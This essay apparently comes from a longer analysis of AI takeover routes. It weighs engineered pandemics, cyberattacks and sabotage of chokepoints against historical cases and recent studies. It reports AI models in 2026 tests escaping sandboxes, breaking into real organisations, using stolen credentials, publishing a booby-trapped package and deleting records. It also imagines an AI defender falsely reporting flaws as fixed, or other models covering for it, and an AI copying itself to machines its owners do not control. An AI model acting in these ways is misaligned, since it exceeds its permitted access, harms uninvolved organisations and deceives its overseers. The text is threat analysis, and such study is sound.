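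AI clearly helps beginners solve biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems. The beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI alone often did even better than the beginners using it.

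The effect has been much smaller in hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. The group with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to rule out chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled a piece of real virology work. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. A randomly chosen half could use the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while the rest had only the internet.

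| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the first row, the groups differ by one person, and the difference in the second just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI having slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the weeks.

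Some readers took this as proof that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND then went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks, and their findings weaken that reading. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) they concentrate on one task in the AI group that began with a choice the participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them, or 21 percent, finished the task, which looked like a lack of practical skill. In fact 27 people in the AI group had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more the wrong method, often after bad advice from the AI. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. (The people who chose well may also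 have been the more careful ones, in which case 41 percent is too optimistic for the others.)

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger benefit, though more than half of the people who had everything right on paper still failed in the lab.

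Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that faith in tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They think much of what people call tacit can be broken into parts that an AI can put into words, and they judge that models from 2024 already gave accurate guidance on difficult virology work. But their evidence comes from conversations with the models, and the 2025 trial showed how much can go wrong between good advice and a working result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from programmes whose staff had no AI to ask, so we can't use it to estimate how much faster staff at the plant in Kazakhstan would have learned with one.

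These trials also tested beginners, and an AI might work with experienced people or with machines. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory called AutoDNA in which AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments on request. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some of its breakdowns and interpreted some of the results (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The laboratory also did not handle living cells or animals. So far, this kind of automation reduces the skill a user needs by moving it to the people who keep the laboratory running.

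So an attacker using a contagious pathogen would not need mass production, and would need far less upstream industry than a maker of nuclear weapons. It would still need know-how that most programmes have found hard to acquire. Current AI probably lowers this barrier, but nobody has measured well by how much.

### Why disease is a poor lever of power

Disease has helped to decide conquests. In the sixteenth century, epidemics from Europe killed a large share of the people in the Aztec and Inca empires, while the Spaniards, many of whom had gained immunity in childhood, suffered much less. An AI couldn't be infected at all, and it would lack the fear of infecting its own side that restrains human governments. But the Spaniards didn't plan those epidemics, and they needed thousands of local allies to take and hold the empires. The people they conquered also didn't know how to stop the disease.

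An attacker cannot aim a contagious disease at one country and spare another, or recall it after a change of plan. The unpredictability that Carus describes gets worse after release, because the pathogen keeps changing in millions of people, outside anyone's control. If an AI released a pathogen while it still needed engineers to run its power stations, the disease would infect them too.

For the same reason, disease makes a bad threat. As with nuclear threats, people have reason to give in only if complying makes them safer than resisting. Once a contagious disease is spreading, it infects people whether or not they complied, so even enormous harm gives nobody a reason to comply. The attacker could in principle protect those who gave in, but it would have to make and distribute enough vaccine for whole countries, which would again require mass production.

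In theory, a threat works better before release, since compliance could still prevent the harm. But the attacker has to convince people that the weapon exists and would work. A nuclear power can set off one bomb in a desert and keep the others, but a convincing demonstration of a contagious disease could start the threatened outbreak and would give scientists something to study.

People also change their behaviour, which the equation for z ignores. If each case would normally infect two others and people cut their contacts by 60 percent, each case infects only 0.8. A thousand current cases then lead to about 4,000 more before the outbreak dies out, whereas without the change 80 percent of the population would be infected. An outbreak that doubles every five days also takes 150 days to double 30 times, and nearly all of the infections come in the last few weeks. Halting it after 20 doublings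 would prevent 99.9 percent of them.

Isolation partly helps the attacker by disrupting the economy, because people who stay at home don't run factories. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries closed much of their economies for months but kept their power stations, armies and governments working, so a disease of that severity would not deprive an opponent of much for long. A much deadlier disease would do more damage, but it would also frighten people into much stricter isolation.

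Medicine also adapts. Moderna had a first batch of its COVID vaccine within weeks of scientists sequencing the virus, although testing it and making enough for everyone took far longer. Here the defenders, rather than the attacker, need efficient factories, because the attacker can manage with tiny quantities. But the defenders already have those factories. If an outbreak begins from a single strain, one good vaccine may also work against nearly all of it, at least until the pathogen changes enough to escape.

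Governments have begun preparing for AI to speed up both sides of this contest. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The article also cites RAND, which warns that no single safeguard can prevent AI from giving such help and recommends several layers.

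Even a pandemic that overcame all this would probably leave isolated groups of survivors, as RAND researchers have argued. An AI that wanted everyone dead would still have to find the survivors. If it wanted people to work for it instead, it would have killed many of the people it needed and given the rest a strong reason to refuse.

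## Cyberattacks, which cost almost nothing to copy

An attacker can copy malicious software a million times at almost no cost, and some of it spreads from machine to machine by itself, as a pathogen spreads between hosts. Its author can also program it to attack only certain machines and to stop at a certain point, which is an advantage over a pathogen, but in practice attackers have often lost control of it.

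### Free copies and expensive access

The cost of software follows the same formula as the cost of the Manhattan Project's bombs, F + v × n, but the cost of an extra copy, v, is close to zero, so nearly all of the total is the upfront spending, F. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* divides the work into four tasks. Attackers have to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it without anyone noticing, gain control of the system, and keep control long enough to have the effect they want. These tasks take skilled people and time but very little industry, because the attackers use ordinary computers and the damage happens on the victim's machines.

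Weaknesses also become less useful once defenders discover an attack, because they can delete the malicious program and issue a *patch*, an update that closes the hole. The most valuable flaws are *zero-days*, which attackers exploit before any patch is publicly available. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers counted 100 of these in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. All 90 from 2025 now have patches, according to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, but a patch only protects computers on which it has been installed.

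An attacker who wants to keep attacking therefore needs a steady supply of new flaws. If it finds g flaws a month and each lasts T months on average before someone fixes it, its stock settles at

usable flaws = g × T

RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that a secret software flaw lasted 6.9 years on average, or about 83 months. An attacker who found one a month could build up a stock of about 83. If defenders got better at searching and the average life fell to six months, the same attacker would have only about six. Using a flaw also shortens its life, because victims investigate. A long cyber campaign is therefore also a war of attrition, in which the attacker needs researchers, rather than factories, to replace what it loses.

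A million copies of a program don't help if one countermeasure can stop them all, which is called a common-cause failure. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher halted most of the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before doing any damage.

### What the best-known attacks achieved

The figures for the Ukrainian attacks below come mainly from Maschmeyer, who interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and used technical reports and leaked documents. The last case was an accident.

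| Case | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | About 5 years | Damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant | Months, to replace machines |
| Ukrainian election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted its computers before a presidential vote | 20 hours at most |
| Western Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | 6 hours |
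| Kyiv's power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut about 200 megawatts just before midnight | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data across Ukraine and abroad | Days to weeks, with some data lost for good |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | None | Crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to more than a week |

Stuxnet is the standard example of a cyberattack that broke machinery. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimate that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The attack also depended on detailed knowledge of one plant (The Wilson Quarterly, 2012).

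The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid took more preparation than NotPetya and achieved much less. The 2015 blackout affected less than 1 percent of the population and ended when staff switched to manual control. The hackers were lucky to get that far, because all the companies had noticed them months earlier and done nothing. For the second attack, they spent another year on a program that could in theory have caused lasting physical damage. A basic mistake made the destructive part fail, and the operators, who had learned from the year before, restored power even faster. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more harm to the same grid.

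NotPetya was the only one of Russia's operations in the study that measurably hurt Ukraine's economy. The hackers adapted an existing program and built it to spread by itself, so it reached many more computers than they could have attacked one by one. It spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk and even to Russia's state oil company. A former White House official put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, which is about a third of what the Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation.

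CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs with deep access on its customers' computers. In July 2024, a bug in its quality checks let a faulty update go out to customers. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but machines that had already crashed often needed repair by hand. The failure grounded thousands of flights, caused delays at hospitals and disrupted banks' payment systems (Global News, *CrowdStrike outage, cyberattacks a ‘wake-up call’ to dangers of big tech reliance*, 2024). Delta Air Lines was still recovering days later, according to AP's *Technology's grip on modern life*.

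This accident is the best evidence that one action can disable computers all over the world at once. But CrowdStrike already had its customers' permission to change their machines, and an attacker would first have to steal that access. An attacker who succeeded could do more harm than the accident did, because deliberate damage may be much harder to undo than an update whose cause the supplier knew within hours.

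### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains the disappointing results with a *trilemma*, a choice among three things that an attacker can't fully have together:

- *Speed* is how soon the operation produces an effect after work on it begins.
- *Intensity* combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it hits.
- *Control* is the attacker's command of the target system and of the consequences.

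Improving a cyberattack's speed, impact or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who hurry have less time to study a system, so they make mistakes and victims catch them more often. If they attack more machines, more people might notice, and the program may spread to places they never intended. Extra care takes time and usually means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets. Stuxnet's makers took years to combine serious damage with precision, but the program still escaped the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus firm found it.

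The Ukrainian cases mostly fit a trade-off between speed, damage and control. The attack on the election commission was quick, but the hackers overlooked the commission's backups, and it restored the system before polling day. The two attacks on the power grid were slow and ambitious, and both fell short. NotPetya was fast and reached a huge number of machines, but its makers could not contain it. BadRabbit, later in 2017, took twice as long to prepare and stayed under control, but did little damage.

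Five operations is a small sample, though, and the same group of Russian hackers probably carried out four of them. Intensity can also be judged in different ways. NotPetya hurt each target less than a blackout could have but hit many more targets, so it could rank above or below the grid attacks. And loss of control is a drawback only for an attacker who minds the side effects. Russia risked harming its own companies, while an AI might care only about the computers it ran on.

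Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that the theory ignores several factors that affect how useful cyber operations can be. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that states can use these operations in many settings, but the trilemma applies in all of them because hacking always relies on secretly exploiting someone else's system. He expects hacking to be less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. He also says the trilemma holds only with everything else equal, and allows for rare successes by hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. A sufficiently capable AI could have the skill, and might then be faster, more damaging and more precise than any human group, even if it still had to trade these qualities off against each other.

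Other sceptics argue from the definition of war. Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, defines cyber war as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code, and argues that it has never happened and probably never will. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replies that force, violence and lethality are different things, so the lack of bloodshed in cyberattacks doesn't rule out cyber war. For the takeover question, whether an attack counts as war matters less than whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

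The political scientist Erik Gartzke objects on more practical grounds that most cyber damage is temporary, so it changes little unless someone uses the interruption to do something permanent, usually with armed force. His frequent co-author Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet showed how much expertise and organisation a serious attack needs, and that this favours strong states over weak ones. The two also point out that defenders can deceive intruders, for instance by luring them into fake systems.

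Russia tried the combination Gartzke had in mind. About an hour before its full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military relied on. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, including Starlink satellites, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. In December 2023, hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said they had been in the company's network since at least May. Kyivstar took about a week to restore everything, but neither attack visibly changed the course of the war.

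*A new and better quiet option?* (Maschmeyer, 2023) argues that covert operations can manipulate a government's policy, erode its strength or overthrow it, but that cyber operations can only erode its strength. One example of such erosion is the sabotage of refrigeration in about 700 supermarkets, which France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

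### AI and the supply of flaws

All these cases date from before AI could do much of the work. In 2026 the cost of finding flaws fell sharply. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly listed software flaws by 13 November, against about 48,000 in the whole of 2025, as KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to searches with AI. Some of the rise is bookkeeping, because organisations that maintain the lists have also added old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). (Its forecast for the year was out of date within months.)

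The most publicised search is Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic lets selected organisations look for flaws with its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws by May. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic gave too few details for anyone to check and that almost none of the flaws had patches yet. By November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's listed flaws, about 0.5 percent. The gap is probably due in part to delay, since finders often keep a flaw private until its owner has fixed it. Others were credited with the remaining 99.5 percent, so the ability to find flaws isn't limited to one company.

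Finding a flaw is only the first of the four tasks, and the evidence on actual attacks is mixed. VulnCheck knows of 1,363 flaws that attackers exploited in 2026, and the share of flaws exploited has held steady at about 1.4 percent. Since the total number of flaws doubled, a steady share would mean that the number exploited roughly doubled too. But the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The two lists may well use different rules for what to include, so the trend is unclear.

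Attackers have become faster. One security firm puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known exploitation is much longer, but it also fell, from 120 days to 80. Attackers are also using AI for more of the work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The Next Web reported that in 2026 a criminal group used AI to find a new flaw and planned to exploit it widely, but Google says it discovered the plan in time.

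### AI models that broke into real companies

The clearest evidence of what AI can do without a human hacker comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. The models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Business Standard cites a Bloomberg report that the breach took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. But OpenAI says the models used a substantial amount of computing power just to reach the internet.

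Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, were enough to get in. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

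Anthropic first thought these incidents were mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it concluded that the models had misbehaved by discounting strong evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their task recklessly. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. In a simulated copy of the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. None of the models in the real incidents tried to hide what it had done, worked with other AIs or pursued any goal beyond the test.

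The incidents weaken the trilemma's limit on speed more than its limits on control and intensity. AI can clearly make hacking faster, and it can run many attempts at once. But control was poor. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, and the model then used credentials stolen from that company. The intensity was also fairly low. In the most damaging of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Nobody was trying to cause a catastrophe, so these cases are weak evidence of the most an AI could do. They are better evidence that ordinary organisations would often fail to notice an AI's intrusion.

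### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Defenders have a lasting advantage because a flaw they fix stays fixed for everyone who installs the patch. Software companies can also search their own code before anyone else sees it. Google's own staff found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one update of its Chrome browser. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026).

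But a defender who fixes most flaws may still be easy to break into. If an attacker knows of m flaws in a system, and the defender has independently found and fixed each with probability s, the chance that at least one still works is

1 − s^m

If there are ten flaws and defenders fix 90 percent of them on average, the attacker gets in 65 percent of the time. Fixing 99 percent lowers that to about 10 percent. Defenders need to fix nearly every flaw, and many fall far short because some old equipment no longer receives patches.

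An attacker who wants to disable many systems at once needs every attack to work. With a 65 percent chance against each of ten independent systems, all ten attacks succeed only about 1 percent of the time. If the systems share software, however, one flaw may open all ten. The CrowdStrike accident showed how much of the world can depend on a single supplier, which means that many defenders' systems can fail together from one cause.

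Patching also takes work, because people still have to check each flaw, write the fix and install it without breaking anything. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Emergency patches often go into central systems within hours and without full testing, so they can cause the outages they are meant to prevent.

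That November, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. A separate network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patching was probably a major factor, though the causes remained unclear. If they are right, the threat of cyberattacks can cause outages even when no one attacks, because defenders hurry to patch their systems.

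The burden of fixing flaws may be more manageable than their total number suggests. Help Net Security reported in June that the number needing urgent attention had stayed flat, and the US cybersecurity agency has since told organisations to prioritise flaws that attackers already exploit or that affect internet-facing machines. Over several years, AI will probably help defenders of well-maintained software more than it helps attackers, but neglected systems are likely to become easier targets in the meantime.

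This forecast assumes that both sides have similar AI. An AI that was much better than anything its opponents had could find flaws that their searches missed, so s would be low and its stock would last longer. Defenders also increasingly rely on AI to find and fix flaws. If that AI were the attacker, it could leave some flaws open and report that it had fixed them. Checking its work with other models would help only if they were good enough and not inclined to cover for it.

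### Forcing a government to comply

There is no clear public case of a cyberattack alone making a government give in on a major issue. Estonia suffered weeks of attacks on its banks, media and ministries in 2007 after it moved a Soviet war memorial, but didn't move it back. In 2022 criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded up to $20 million. The government declared an emergency and refused to pay. Stuxnet didn't persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. (A government that gave in quietly might never appear in this record, so it isn't proof that such threats always fail.)

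Cyberattacks are hard to use as threats, because any convincing demonstration helps the victim find and fix the flaw. An attacker who keeps the weapon secret can still use it later, but can't frighten anyone with it in the meantime.

Criminals make companies pay by encrypting their data and selling them the key. The ransom is usually small compared with the damage, and the key gives victims a reason to comply that they wouldn't have if threatened with a spreading disease. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying was pointless because it gave victims no working way to recover their data. An AI could offer a real key, but people would lose far more by giving it lasting power than by paying a ransom. They would also have to believe that the AI wouldn't lock them out again.

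Cyberattacks therefore look more useful to an AI as a way to get other things. It could steal money, computing power or secrets, or copy itself to machines that its owners don't control, without anyone having to give in. It might also try to take over existing weapons. An outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's would give it a few days before people repaired their computers, which would matter only if it had some way to use that time.

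## Sabotage of critical nodes and chokepoints

The owners of hacked computers can usually restore them within days or weeks, often without buying anything new. Physical sabotage can do longer-lasting damage, because someone has to rebuild or replace what the attacker destroyed. An attacker with few weapons would want to aim them at critical nodes, the parts that the rest of a network depends on. Armies and spies have tried this many times, but have often achieved less than the planners hoped.

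### Why losing a hub is worse than losing a random part

The best-known theory of such attacks comes from physics. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had random links, so most of its nodes had about four. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a *scale-free* network, in which a few *hubs* have a huge number of links and a large majority of nodes have only two or three.

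In a scale-free network of this size, the share of nodes with at least k links is roughly 4/k². About 1 percent of nodes have 20 or more links, and about four nodes in the network have 100 or more. The random network would be very unlikely to have even one node with 20 links.

When Albert and colleagues deleted 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes didn't change. When they deleted the most connected 5 percent instead, it doubled. Random failures mostly hit nodes that few others depend on. A random loss of 5 percent has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of sparing all ten of the biggest hubs, whereas a deliberate attacker removes those ten first. In the network without hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference.

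The scale-free network broke apart once about 18 percent of its nodes, or 1,800, had been deleted, starting with the biggest hubs. On a map of the internet from around 2000, which had 6,209 nodes, the threshold was about 3 percent, or nearly 190 nodes. So a network that physicists would call very fragile can still be far too big for an attacker with ten weapons to break apart.

A map of links also leaves out what flows along them. When part of a power grid fails, the current spreads over the remaining paths according to physical laws, so the load may shift to places the map doesn't suggest. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared maps with simulated blackouts in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. In both, deliberate attacks did more harm on average than random failures. But in individual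 simulations, the correlation between the connections lost and the size of the blackout was only about 0.48, so the map accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Hines and colleagues concluded that maps alone can mislead. An attacker who relied on one might well waste a weapon on an unimportant part of the grid.

### Flow lost and time to recover

Both studies stop at the damage itself, before anyone has repaired anything. How much an attack achieves depends heavily on what people do next, and a rough working rule is

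total effect = flow lost × time until repair, substitution or rerouting

If a plant that makes 40 percent of a country's supply of some part stops for ten days, the country loses four days' supply. If users have enough stock to cover the missing supply for S days and the outage lasts T days, the shortage lasts T − S days, and there is no shortage if S is at least T.

The attacker can prolong an outage by striking again whenever the owners finish their repairs. The number of attempts this takes is roughly

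attempts = nodes × duration / (repair time × chance that an attempt succeeds)

Keeping one node shut for a year takes 26 successful attacks if people can repair it in two weeks, and 52 attempts if only half succeed. If repairs take more than a year, one successful attack is enough. An attacker with few weapons should care about repair time as much as about how important the target looks.

### Ball bearings and oil in the Second World War

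In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, and nearly every machine with moving parts needed them. American bombers badly damaged the plants on 17 August. By September, output there had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level, according to the US government's Strategic Bombing Survey. The Americans damaged the plants again on 14 October, but they lost 60 of their 291 aircraft and then stayed away for four months.

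Germany used the time to move production to other places, redesign equipment to need fewer or simpler bearings, draw on its stocks, and buy more bearings from Sweden. Its machine tools had also survived much better than the buildings around them. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, thought the raids failed because they stopped. He said after the war that continuous attacks would have brought arms production to a standstill within about four months.

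The campaign against German oil is some evidence for Speer's view of persistence, though not for his forecast. Germany made much of its fuel from coal in a small number of large plants, which American bombers began to attack in earnest in May 1944. Production at these plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. The bombers kept returning as repair crews restarted the plants. They attacked the huge plant at Leuna 22 times in less than a year and held its output to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

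This took 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs for Leuna alone, compared with only about 12,000 tons for the entire ball-bearing industry. The fuel shortage grounded German aircraft, cut short the training of new pilots and left tanks stranded. Bombing did not cause the whole shortage, because the Soviet army also took Romania's oil fields in August 1944. Germany still fought until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. The most successful attack on critical nodes in the war therefore needed an enormous bomber fleet, which only a country with efficient mass production could have built and kept supplied.

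### Whether anything is really essential

The economist Mancur Olson thought that planners had misunderstood what makes a target essential. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he concluded that hardly any particular good is essential. A country has essential needs, such as enough calories, but it can usually meet them in another way if it is willing to devote enough resources to it. Olson studied Britain's food supply during the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, when enemies tried to cut off its imports. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain, people ate crops that would otherwise have fed animals, and in the world wars the government rationed food.

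A shortage also does less harm than its size suggests because people give up the least important uses first. A country that loses a fifth of its bearings can cut their use in civilian goods before it cuts their use in aircraft. A small industry that everyone depends on is easy to bomb, but on this reasoning it is a worse target than it looks, because a large economy can replace something that small at little cost.

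Olson's argument leaves out the short run, when producers can't change their methods. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, model the closure of shipping routes over that period. A refinery without crude oil makes nothing, and the factories that use its products then run short too. Veetil and Vemmarath estimate that closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, would cut world output by about 2.8 percent if there were no way round it. About four-fifths of that loss starts with producers who run short of inputs. Allowing for pipelines that bypass the strait lowers the estimate by at most half. The model excludes emergency reserves and the cuts in consumption that people make when prices rise, so it overstates the loss from a real closure.

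The two views differ mainly in timescale. A refinery can't replace crude oil within a week, but a country can make many adjustments in two years. An attacker therefore has to achieve its goal before people adapt, or keep attacking as new arrangements replace the old ones.

### Two raids with very little equipment

Germany's wartime nuclear programme got its heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons in a reactor, from one plant at Vemork in Norway. A British attempt to attack the plant in November 1942 failed when two gliders crashed. In February 1943, nine Norwegians trained in Britain got into the plant, blew up the production equipment, destroying about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and escaped without firing a shot.

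The plant was producing again within a few months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943 and did little harm to the equipment that made heavy water, but the Germans then decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 three saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, killing 18 people.

This is one of the most impressive acts of sabotage on record for the effort involved, but it probably didn't decide anything, because Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Heavy water was critical only because the Germans had rejected graphite, which the Americans used successfully instead. An opponent's node may be irreplaceable because the opponent has made a mistake, and it may become replaceable once someone notices the mistake.

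On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. Ukraine was making that many drones about every 15 minutes that year, but the operation took about a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them.

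Even by the lower figure, the attack did a great deal of damage for the effort involved, since Russia no longer makes these bombers and cannot easily replace them. Under the working rule, the time to recover is very long, but the flow lost was modest because Russia still had most of its bombers and could also launch missiles from ships and from the ground. In the following weeks, it sent larger waves of drones against Ukraine than ever before.

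### How Iran emptied the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's campaign against shipping in the Strait of Hormuz is the largest recent test of how much an attacker can gain from a chokepoint. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, Iran warned ships to stay out, fired on some that didn't, and laid mines. Veetil and Vemmarath report that recorded transits fell by 96 percent between February and March.

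This had never happened before, although Iran and Iraq had attacked Gulf shipping throughout the "Tanker War" of 1984 to 1988. Those attacks hit 451 ships but disrupted less than 2 percent of Gulf shipping. The rate of attack may explain part of the difference. Attackers hit a ship about once every four days in the 1980s, whereas there was about one attack a day in the first three weeks of the 2026 war.

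Estimates of how far Hormuz traffic fell differ because organisations count different ships. Many vessels now switch off the transponders that broadcast their position, so counts based on these signals miss them. The counts below come from Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), Arab News' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single digits, data shows*, and Outlook India (2026).

| Source of the count | What it covers | Ships per day |
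|---|---|---|
| Joint Maritime Information Center | Average for 2025 | About 138 |
| Kpler, a ship-tracking company | Large commercial ships before the war | About 125 |
| Kpler | Ships with transponders on, one day in September | 7 |
| UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO) | All known transits, week ending 11 November | 44 |
| UKMTO | The part of that total seen through transponders | About 12 |
| US Navy | Crossings with US help, 22 to 25 November | About 32 |

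UKMTO puts its November total about 65 percent below the pre-war level. Nearly three-quarters of that total came from US Navy reports that the agency couldn't verify. The 7 ships that Kpler saw in September are 95 percent below the 2025 figure of 138, but much of that difference comes from ships travelling with their transponders off.

Counts of attacks differ too. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational body, recorded 177 incidents between 1 March and early November, according to Gulf News. The International Maritime Organization had confirmed 138 by 17 November, with 25 seafarers killed. UKMTO warns that most attacks go unreported, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, 177 incidents over that period is fewer than one a day, a tiny number beside the millions of drones in Ukraine.

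Brent crude, the global oil benchmark, rose quickly from about $73 a barrel before the war to a brief peak of $126.41 on 30 April (Liu, Yang and Ziady, 2026, *Oil briefly touches $126, its highest price in four years*). It went that high partly because the futures contract for June delivery expired that day and few people were still trading it. Oil for July delivery cost about $110.

One way to apply the working rule is to measure the lost oil. Outlook India quotes US government estimates that 21.1 million barrels a day flowed through the strait in the second quarter of 2025, 5.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, and 9.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. The shortfall from the 2025 level over those two quarters of 2026 comes to about 2.6 billion barrels, equal to four months of full closure. Veetil and Vemmarath made a similar calculation for the five and a half months from 28 February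 to 15 August. They got the equivalent of 4.21 months of full closure for oil passing through the strait, but only 2.69 months after allowing for oil that went by other routes.

### Why a few attacks kept so many ships away

Iran stopped far more ships than it hit. UKMTO counted 325 transits in a week in early November, 65 percent below normal, so about 600 were missing. Attackers hit at least 11 ships in and around the strait in roughly the same week, which means about 55 ships stayed away for each one hit.

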